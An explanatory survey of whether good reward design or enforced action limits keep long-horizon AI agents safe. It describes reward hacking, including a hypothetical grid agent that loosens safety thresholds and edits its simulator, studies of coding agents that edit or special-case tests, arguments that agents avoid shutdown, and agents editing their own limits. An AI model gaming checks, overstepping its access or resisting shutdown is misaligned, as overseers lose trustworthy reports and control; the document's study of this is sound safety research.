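# Objective Design and Enforced Action Limits as Routes to Safety for Long-Horizon Optimising Agents

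## Two ways to make an agent safe: its goal and its permitted actions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents steer robots. Others are language models that run software tools in a loop, and companies now use these to write code, answer customers and operate cloud services. Engineers can try to make an agent safe by giving it a goal whose pursuit does no harm, or by restricting what it can do, whatever its goal. Researchers disagree about whether good enough work on the goal makes the restriction unnecessary. The disagreement matters most for agents that plan over many steps.

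### Goals, rewards and horizons

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the whole history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes, and training or programming pushes the agent to make the total large.

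Later rewards are usually given less weight through a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The agent then maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, and all future rewards count equally at γ = 1. For values in between, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/(1 − γ) as the "effective horizon", a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and a reward 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its value. With γ = 0.999, it is 1,000 steps, and the same reward keeps about 90%.

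"Horizon" can also mean the number of steps over which a safety guarantee has to hold. An agent that looks ten steps ahead may run for a million steps, so the two horizons can differ greatly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give an example of how a sensible goal goes wrong in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that manages its power grid. The company's true objective is what it wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. This includes reliable electricity, safe equipment, and many conditions nobody thinks to mention. The agent instead works towards a proxy objective, a written or learned stand-in, which here rewards few outages and code that passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk.

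Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. An agent trying to reduce outages therefore loosens the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the simulation tests. It continues to score well on both outages and tests while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that fails the true one. The grid example is hypothetical, but Marklund and colleagues liken it to recent reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

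The agent needs skill to cause the damage in the story. An idle agent would leave the grid as its human staff had run it, and an agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted. The agent also needs a consequentialist objective, which scores only outcomes and not the actions that led to them. Under such an objective, an outage avoided by disabling the protection scores the same as one avoided by better maintenance. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the company could patch this fault once somebody noticed it, but the theorem behind their example concerns faults that nobody has listed in advance.

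### Where a prohibition can sit

The company could also forbid the agent to loosen the thresholds. It could put that prohibition in any of several places, which differ in what determines the agent's choice.

| Where the prohibition sits | What the company does | What settles whether the thresholds change |
|---|---|---|
| In the reward | Subtracts 10 points for loosening the thresholds | Whether the expected gain is more than 10 points |
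| In trained habits | Trains the agent until it reliably declines | The tendencies that training left behind, and how well they carry over to new situations |
| In the step that selects actions | Deletes threshold edits from the options before the agent picks one | The filter, as long as the agent cannot alter it |
| In a permission system outside the agent | Gives the agent's account no write access to the threshold settings | The access rules, whatever the agent calculates |

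A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty of this kind. Leike and colleagues point out that bigger rewards later on can offset large negative rewards. Far-sightedness makes the problem worse. Suppose that looser thresholds prevent one outage every 50 steps and that each prevented outage earns 1 point. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the whole future stream at about 0.005 points, so the 10-point penalty easily deters it. An agent with γ = 0.999 values the same stream at about 19.5 points, so it accepts the penalty and loosens the thresholds.

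An agent can also be trained to restrain itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a constitution for them in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution includes a short list of "hard constraints", such as never assisting an attack with biological weapons. Claude is meant to treat these as "boundaries or filters" that rule out some actions from the start, not weigh them against its other aims. They limit what Claude itself does and do not direct it to prevent such attacks. Claude learns these constraints through training, so if the training fails, nothing in the constitution itself stops a prohibited action.

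A written instruction in an agent's prompt depends on the same kind of tendency. For this reason, *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for governing tool-using agents while they run, ranks prompts as the weakest place for constraints. The code that dispatches the agent's actions is stronger, though an agent might get round it by another path. Tools that themselves refuse a request are stronger still, and controls outside the agent's process, such as network rules and account permissions, are the strongest.

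The top and bottom of that ranking differ in what decides whether an action goes ahead. An enforced action limit is a restriction applied by a component whose decision is not determined by the agent's optimisation. We can test for this by holding the requested action fixed and changing what the agent expects to gain from it. If the decision changes, the limit is not enforced. The penalty fails this test, as the arithmetic above shows, and the account without write access passes it.

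Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* gives a clear commercial example. A customer-service agent can issue refunds only through a gateway, which rejects any refund above the purchase price and any second refund on an order. The owner can therefore calculate the most the agent could refund, even without knowing what a dishonest customer might talk it into. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on products of this type, so he has an interest in the case he makes.

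Real systems do not always fit just one of these categories. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, covers methods that intervene while the robot is choosing an action, rather than relying on training alone. Some mask forbidden actions, which removes them as options. Others only lower their weight, so the robot can still choose them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) lists masking alongside replacement (swapping a forbidden action for a safe one) and projection (moving it to a nearby permitted one), and notes that some of these methods use learned components to check safety. A learned checker can be wrong in the same ways as a learned reward function. If training also rewards the agent for actions that the checker approves, the agent's optimisation begins to influence the checker's verdicts.

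The separation also fails if an agent can change its own limits. The grid agent can edit its simulator. If it can also edit the file that holds its access rules, it can remove any limit the permission system sets. The stricter designs, including permission systems and the model-based checkers known as shields, must prevent such edits before they can provide any guarantee.

### Why the number of steps matters

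Even a small risk of a serious breach at each step becomes large over enough steps. If each step independently has a chance p of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, this is about 63% over 1,000 steps. Cutting p to 0.001% reduces it to about 1%, but it rises to 9.5% if the agent runs for 10,000 steps.

Agents have been given longer and longer tasks. Besanson cites a 2025 UK AI Security Institute report that found the length of software task AI systems could finish on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. If the number of steps grows in proportion, tasks would have eight times as many steps after two years of that trend, and the risk a developer can tolerate at each step would fall to about an eighth.

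The assumption of an equal chance at every step is convenient, but there is evidence against it even for ordinary mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time fitted the performance of AI agents on a set of research-engineering tasks. He gave up that assumption in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate fell over the course of a task for every model examined.

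The correction is large for long tasks. If an agent completes tasks of a given length half the time, a constant failure rate predicts that it will complete a task ten times as long in 0.1% of attempts. The curve Hamilton fitted, with its typical shape parameter of 0.6, predicts about 6%. These figures measure whether the agent finishes the work, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of safety breaches.

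For an agent that searches for gains, the assumption fails in a more serious way, because p depends on what the agent is looking for rather than staying fixed. Suppose the grid agent considers 50 candidate actions at each of 1,000 steps, and at one of those steps one candidate is a threshold change that would raise its score. An agent that picks at random has a 2% chance of taking it, while an agent that ranks the candidates by expected reward will certainly take it unless another candidate at that step scores higher. A test on a weaker agent that never considered the threshold change would have recorded no breaches.

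Whether or not the steps are independent, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step, so 1,000 steps at 0.001% give at most 1%. But the 0.001% must hold for the policy the agent follows after its search, and a figure measured on an earlier or weaker policy may not. An enforced limit is appealing partly because it requires an estimate of the chance that the access control fails, instead of the chance that the thresholds change. This helps less if the agent is also searching for faults in the access control.

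### Can objective design do the whole job?

The strong form of the case for objective design is that an agent with the right reward function needs no separate limits. Leike and colleagues, most of them then at DeepMind, came close to this view in 2018. They proposed a kind of reward learning, which infers the objective from human choices, corrections or demonstrations. A model learns the user's intentions from feedback, and the agent then trains to maximise the score the model gives it. They meant this as "a one-stop solution" for a class of problems that includes harmful side effects, resistance to being switched off and escape from containment.

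A short existence proof supports the aim of making an agent safe through its goal. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should. If H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies always keep the agent's history in H. This function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. In the grid example, the agent would receive no reward once its history contained a loosened threshold.

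The proof is sound but settles little, because it assumes that something can tell which histories belong to H. Leike and colleagues openly state that their programme assumes a model can learn user intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy" from a practical amount of feedback, and that the agent's training then comes close enough to the optimum. The accuracy needed depends on how strongly the agent exploits the remaining errors. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, increasingly looks solvable. He also listed worrying signs in early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, such as a version of Claude that gamed its test cases and an OpenAI model with high rates of deception in evaluations.

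*Parallax* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that prompts, output filters and training from human feedback improve a model's judgments but don't constrain its actions, much like a written security policy that a computer's operating system doesn't enforce. It proposes separating the part of the agent that reasons from the part that executes, so that neither can do the other's job, and placing an independent validator between them. Brooker reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that agents are useful because they find their own way round obstacles, and that any attempt to guarantee safety by constraining how they think works against this.

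The two sides are partly answering different questions. Leike and colleagues ask whether a good enough objective exists and whether a machine could learn it. *Parallax* addresses what an engineer can promise without knowing how well the machine learned the objective, and its argument is stronger on that narrower question. But somebody has to write the rule that a validator enforces, and Besanson concedes that if the rule misses a class of harmful actions, the system will faithfully comply with the wrong specification.

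Many of the same people favour combining the two approaches. Leike and colleagues suggest learning constraints alongside the reward function, because they think blocking an action can work better than penalising it. Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's judgment and describes the hard constraints as a backstop. When it announced the constitution, it argued that bright lines make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but admitted that they can give the wrong result in situations nobody anticipated.

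For the grid, the combined approach would use a learned objective for thousands of routine maintenance choices and a permission system to control access to the thresholds and the simulator. Leike and colleagues note that this requires people to understand beforehand which actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome. The grid example makes it clear that the simulator needs protection, but a utility would have to draw up its list before the agent's first day, without that example to guide it.

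## Why a nearly right objective can fail under strong optimisation

The utility could forbid its agent fewer actions if the agent's objective were close enough to the true one that the remaining errors did no harm. Several mathematical results suggest that being close is not enough, because an agent that searches hard for high scores tends to find the cases where its objective is wrong. These results rest on assumptions, some of which fit real systems much better than others.

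### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, as a proxy objective does when an agent optimises it.

A calculation shows how a nearly perfect measure can fail. Suppose the grid agent generates plans at random and carries out the one with the highest proxy score. For 999 plans in 1,000, the proxy score equals the true value, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining plan in 1,000 edits the simulator, which gives it a proxy score of 100 and a true value of −10.

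| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan edits the simulator | Expected true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.1 |

The proxy is exactly right about 99.9% of plans, yet a wider search turns a gain into a heavy loss. How wide the search can be before this happens depends on how common the bad plans are. If they made up one plan in 100,000, the agent could consider 1,000 plans and still expect a true value of 3.1. An engineer who has seen good results from a few searches of 30 plans can't tell whether bad plans make up one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

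Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI are in this engineer's position. They first describe errors that remain even when the written objective is perfect. A model of limited size can't represent the ideal policy, its training data are a finite sample, and its training stops short of the best available solution. None of these errors can be negative, so they can't cancel out, and a trained model almost certainly falls short of its training objective. Any gap between the written objective and the true one adds further error.

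In the theorems that Maier and colleagues draw on, more optimisation keeps helping when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, because the highest scores then mostly reflect real quality. When extreme errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and optimisation becomes useless or harmful. The theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. That is a reason for caution, but if nobody can measure the extremes, nobody can show that errors dominate them either. The existence of training errors is even weaker evidence, since an error can be too small to matter.

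Two earlier papers studied the problem without assuming particular distributions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a proxy that omits some of the features a person cares about. If all the features draw on the same limited resources, a machine can keep raising the proxy by taking resources away from the omitted features. The paper gives conditions under which this eventually makes the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

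Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, called a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can lower the expected true reward. They found this almost impossible when the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. When two reward functions use genuinely different weights, some shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a proxy that rewards everything equally. The result proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that the harm is large or that an agent would find the change. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies.

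### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. Their agent knows its environment thoroughly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. An outcome is a complete sequence of future observations, such as all the prompts, data and logs that the grid software will ever produce. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1.

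The contemporary value is the best expected true reward of a policy that contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would perform at about this level, since it would fall over and lie there without doing anything useful or harmful. For the grid, the contemporary value is the value of having the present staff continue to run it while the agent does nothing.

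The primordial value is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows its environment but maximises an objective containing no information about the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function would use all its skill to arrange the world in some arbitrary way. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse than a robot that falls over. They have in mind settings where the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is well above it.

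Their threshold for catastrophe ranges from the primordial value plus half a standard deviation of the true reward that such blind optimisation produces, up to the contemporary value. Performance is an average, so a result just below the threshold could mean either a guaranteed moderate loss or some chance of a terrible one. If the threshold is near the top of its range, "catastrophe" includes an agent that is only slightly worse than no agent.

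The last definition is attainability, the highest probability of a given outcome that any policy could achieve in the true environment. Its expected value is the average over the environments the agent might face.

Theorem 1 combines these quantities. Let V be the threshold, b the baseline (the primordial value plus half the standard deviation) and p the highest expected attainability of any outcome. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V, the proxy objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

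(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

The bracketed term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly the number of bits needed to make a choice good with probability V when a blind choice would be good with probability b. The factor 1/p arises because the designer must write the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Any single good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must list many alternatives. If each has a chance p of being attainable, the agent will go through about 1/p of them before it finds one it can reach.

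Marklund and colleagues prove a simplified case that shows where the multiplication comes from. All outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy must rank a good outcome at the top of a typical group. Each group requires the number of bits given in the bracket. Rewards in one group carry no information about rewards in another, so the bits add up across groups.

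### From megabytes to a billion terabytes

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and a highest attainability of one in a billion, the bracketed term is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 3.98 bits. Multiplying this by a billion gives roughly 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

A phone can store that much information, but collecting it from people is harder because a choice between two options yields at most one bit. Four billion such choices at ten seconds each would take 11 million hours, or more than 5,000 working years. A large AI company could afford this, and written text can carry information faster. With these inputs, a safe objective would therefore be expensive but possible.

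The bracket grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, so even a much lower baseline changes little.

| Baseline b | Highest expected attainability p | Bits in the bracket | Minimum information in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | One in a million | 4 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.001 | One in a billion | 4 | 500 megabytes |
| One in a billion | One in a billion | 14 | 1.7 gigabytes |
| One in 2 to the power of 16 trillion | One in a billion | 8 trillion | 1 billion terabytes |

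The last row shows the scale that Marklund and colleagues describe as prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list of alternatives might run to millions or billions of outcomes. But narrowing the choice to some acceptable outcome can take far less information than describing one particular outcome in full. If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, about 10 bits are enough to point to one, however long its full description is. The bracket would reach a terabyte only if acceptable outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

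That could be true of all possible strings of log data, since nearly all are noise. The logs that a real grid could produce are much more orderly, and the paper doesn't estimate what share of them would be acceptable.

Very low attainability also makes the required number of bits enormous. Suppose the logs record 100 events that nobody at the utility cares about. The agent can't influence these events, and they are as unpredictable as coin flips. No policy can then produce any exact log with a probability above one in 2¹⁰⁰. With the baseline back at 0.001, the theorem requires about 5 × 10³⁰ bits.

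### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 can't account for that indifference, because it assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's. Under this assumption, knowing that one log is acceptable gives no information about a log that differs in a single irrelevant entry. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. The reward is the same throughout a cell and independent between cells, and the theorem uses the attainability of a cell instead of that of a single outcome. Logs that differ only in the 100 random events now belong to one cell. If the agent can reach that cell at will, the requirement falls to 4 bits.

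Marklund and colleagues still doubt that generalisation of this kind solves the problem. They consider an environment without randomness, in which the outcomes within a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the factor of a billion remains. If each of a cell's billion outcomes instead has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the agent has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one, and the bound falls from 4 billion bits to about 6. Real environments lie somewhere between these extremes, and the strength of the argument depends on where they lie.

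Timing matters just as much, because the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. In the simplified case, an agent that found out which group was attainable before asking about it would need about 4 bits from the designer instead of 4 billion. Marklund and colleagues propose that agents should keep learning what people want during use. Developers also revise objectives during training, though they can correct only the faults that somebody notices in time. NIST, the US standards agency, notes developers' efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking on coding tasks.

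The company could also choose an objective that doesn't score outcomes alone. For example, it could train the agent to imitate careful engineers, which judges the agent's actions directly. Marklund and colleagues accept that their theorems don't cover such objectives, but they point out that scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. An agent trained only to imitate people has no incentive to outperform them.

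The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and always finds the best policy for its proxy. No existing agent optimises that completely. The training errors that Maier and colleagues list as a source of danger also make this assumption less realistic, because a model that pursues its objective imperfectly will not fully exploit it. Marklund and colleagues prove the bound, but the same paper also shows that a limited amount of optimisation can make even a poor proxy useful.

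Marklund and colleagues note as a caveat that companies often train a system with reinforcement learning, stop early and then deploy it with frozen parameters, so that it no longer learns. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective while in use, though it might still behave as if it did. The authors leave it to future research to determine when frozen systems are safe.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are independent of what the agent can attain, as if good and bad outcomes were equally easy to reach. In practice, people have long worked to make bad outcomes harder to reach, for example by installing circuit breakers to prevent fires and keeping backups to prevent data loss. Enforced action limits deliberately violate the assumption in the same way. A permission system that denies the agent write access to the thresholds makes outcomes with loosened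 thresholds harder to attain because they are bad. Since the theorem covers only the case where nothing but the objective separates good outcomes from bad ones, it does not rule out that an agent with a poor objective and well-chosen limits could be safe.

The objective may also get much of its information with little effort from pretraining, in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text that covers a great deal of what people want and why. At about 16 bits for each token (a word or part of a word), 30 trillion tokens hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is over 100,000 times the 4 billion bits in the worked example, though still millions of times less than a billion terabytes. The bound applies wherever the bits come from, so pretraining doesn't refute it. A short instruction that directs the model to what it has already learned could still be enough, if training makes the agent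 act on that knowledge. Text also describes the environment, so an objective built on a pretrained model doesn't meet the condition of being written in ignorance of the environment.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by modelling alignment as a conversation. A group of N people and AI systems exchange messages about M objectives, in a task with up to D possible states. They finish when, with high probability, their estimates of each objective differ by no more than ε. The participants may start with different beliefs, but they are fully rational and, in the basic version, have unlimited computing power. If agreement is hard under these favourable conditions, it should be no easier in practice.

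In the worst case, N participants with M objectives must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. For one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, this is about 27,000 bits (around 3 kilobytes), ignoring constant factors. The number of objectives therefore becomes an obstacle only when it is astronomically large.

The number of states, D, is a bigger problem. Under further assumptions about how the participants communicate, the lower bound grows to the order of MN²D. A task that depends on 100 on/off switches has about 10³⁰ states, so no pair could finish the conversation. For participants with limited computing power, the work required can grow exponentially in D when they have to agree about rare events. Nayebi also proves that fully rational participants always reach agreement eventually. For one pair and one objective, the number of messages they need grows in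 proportion to D.

These bounds hold for the worst possible objective, one in which each state needs its own judgment. A utility's wishes have more structure than that, since a single instruction such as "Keep the thresholds where they are" covers a huge number of states. As with Theorem 1, the difficulty depends on how far knowledge about one case carries over to others. Nayebi infers that practical objectives should avoid the explosion in states instead of trying to cover everything.

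### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

Other researchers argue that errors in an objective push agents towards gaining power and avoiding shutdown. The best-known theorem is from Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect future reward from there, across many possible reward functions. They then shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each choice is best.

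Suppose a far-sighted agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If we assign four different rewards to these states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the assignments. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. A theorem by Turner and colleagues extends this to networks of states. If the options that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, the first choice is optimal under at least as many reward assignments as the second. They also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

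Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument for catastrophe needs much more than the theorem by Turner and colleagues. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent might use it to save whales. The proof covers only avoiding shutdown. That agents would go on to disempower humanity is a conjecture, for which Turner and colleagues give no extended argument.

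Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it might only count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem's logic most reward functions favour entering it. If so, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to how it would treat shutdown.

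Thorstad's most general objection is that counting the ways rewards could be shuffled among outcomes doesn't show which are likely, because training doesn't assign rewards at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her. Listing more crimes adds more shuffles in which crime comes out best, but it doesn't make the helper any more likely to become a criminal. This is a strong reply to an argument from counting alone. It has less force against Theorem 1, which also starts by treating all outcomes alike but then calculates how much information training must supply to tell them apart.

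To show how much training may already teach a model, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but experiments with coding agents show that such knowledge doesn't reliably control what a model does.

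### Reward hacking in language-model agents

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The researchers altered the tests for problems from two established benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a test for a function that recognises prime numbers might require it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass violated the instructions.

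OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks drawn from real software projects when researchers changed one expected answer in the tests. It cheated in 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one, and in 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. A few programs counted how often the test had called them and returned different answers for the same input.

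These models had frozen parameters, so the results bear on Marklund and colleagues' caveat. No reward depended on passing, yet the agents often behaved as if passing were the goal. They didn't behave like single-minded maximisers, though. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% with their strictest prompt, which told the model to stop when it found a faulty test and not to tailor its code to pass. OpenAI's o3 still cheated in 33% of cases with the same prompt. On the larger software tasks, strict wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

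It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, later compared models under a standard and a stricter test procedure. Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest setting fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter procedure, and Cursor concluded that newer models cheat far more than older ones. GPT models showed no such rise in its tests. Cursor's own model had the largest gap between the two procedures on one of the benchmarks, a result the company had no reason to exaggerate.

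According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model the evaluation organisation METR had tested. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The Decoder reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

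Such cases are not new. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected solutions from across machine learning. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game because they let it feign success. Some cases involve large pretrained models, and the paper concludes that pretraining has not solved the problem and can make it worse. The accounts were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show how often such things happen. Coding tests don't measure catastrophe, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most recorded reward hacking has been benign. There is much stronger evidence that capable agents exploit errors in their objectives than that they will do so disastrously.

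Zhong and colleagues also tried changing what the agents could see and do. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting agents hand a faulty task to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. It did not stop the other methods GPT-5 and o3 used, such as writing code that recognised the tests.

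## Whether a reward function can express a prohibition

When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, they placed the prohibition in the file system, where the agents' scoring could not affect it. A designer can instead write the prohibition into the objective and hope that an agent pursuing it will comply. The prohibition can be a penalty, a cap on expected cost, or a priority that no gain outweighs. These three forms behave differently when the agent could gain from a breach.

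Suppose the grid agent can skip a slow safety check before installing a software update. Skipping it saves time worth 10 points but carries a 1% chance of a blackout. Running the check removes that risk.

| Form of the prohibition | Instruction to the agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtract 500 points for a blackout | Skips the check, because a gain of 10 exceeds an expected loss of 5 |
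| Cap on expected cost | Maximise points while keeping the chance of a blackout at or below 0.5% | Skips the check half the time |
| Lexicographic priority | Choose the lowest chance of a blackout, and use points only to break ties | Never skips the check, however much time it would save |

The word "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and look at the second only when the first letters match.

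### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose skipping a check saves the agent 10 points and carries a 1% risk of a penalty. To deter the agent, the penalty must exceed 10 divided by 1%, which is 1,000 points. If the agent can disable the check permanently, it takes the 1% risk once and saves 10 points on each of the next 1,000 steps. That totals 10,000 points, so the penalty must exceed 1,000,000. If every skipped check carried its own 1% risk, a penalty above 1,000 would still be enough, because the agent would gain only 10 points each time it took the risk. A longer horizon therefore raises the required penalty when a single breach benefits the agent for many steps.

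Discounting changes these figures because a far-sighted agent values the savings more and a short-sighted agent gives less weight to later harm. The table gives the penalty needed if disabling the check saves 10 points on every future step.

| Discount factor | Blackout comes at once | Blackout comes 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 | About 380 million |
| 0.999 | 1 million | About 1.1 million |

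*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, for a broad class of control problems, there is a finite penalty for failure above which every optimal policy is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. This threshold depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the longest time that can pass before a failure. When that time is long compared with the agent's horizon, the required penalty grows exponentially. A penalty that works for one agent can therefore be far too small for another in the same control room.

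*The Oversight Game* (2025) reaches a similar formula for an AI agent that can ask a human for help. The penalty for a violation must exceed the per-step cost of asking and overseeing, divided by (1 − γ)η, where η is the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy. With a cost of 10, γ at 0.999 and η at 1%, the penalty must again exceed 1,000,000. The proof has to assume that η is above zero.

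### The case for reward alone

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) make the best case that a reward function alone is enough to make an agent safe. They look for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent as safe as its environment allows. Their tasks end when the agent reaches one of several final states, some of which are unsafe, and rewards are not discounted. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, wherever it starts. In a dangerous environment, that probability may be well above zero.

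Their "Minmax penalty" has the size

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards for a step. (If R_min is itself harsher than this, the formula uses R_min.) D is the diameter, the longest expected time to reach a final state under any policy that is sure to reach one. C is the controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, Nangue Tasse and colleagues find the starting state where the chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest such difference across all pairs.

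A careless policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D from the task, and it raises the chance of incurring the penalty by at least C. It therefore does worse than a safe policy if the penalty exceeds (R_max − R_min) × D / C, just as dividing 10 points by a 1% risk gave a threshold of 1,000. By the safety theorem, every optimal policy is safe when the penalty is above this threshold, whatever the task rewards within the given range.

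The paper illustrates the formula with a small "chain-walk". From the start, one action leads directly to an unsafe end, and the other leads to a middle state one move from the goal. The agent loses 1 point for every ordinary move. If the penalty for the unsafe end is also 1 point, the agent goes there, because it would lose 2 points reaching the goal. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the agent walks to the goal. The formula gives the same threshold, with a diameter of 2 and a controllability of 1.

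Randomness raises the penalty. Suppose each action at the start has a 40% chance of producing the other action's effect, and the move out of the middle state fails 40% of the time. Controllability drops to 0.2 and the formula now gives a penalty of 10, but calculating the expected rewards directly shows that about 2.7 is enough. This contradicts the theorem's claim that any penalty milder than the formula's makes the optimal policy unsafe. The theorem's other claim, that the formula gives a penalty severe enough for safety, still holds if the definition of C is corrected. As defined, C is zero when two different routes are equally safe, which leaves the formula undefined. The argument works if C is instead the smallest difference above zero, though this could be tiny in a large environment.

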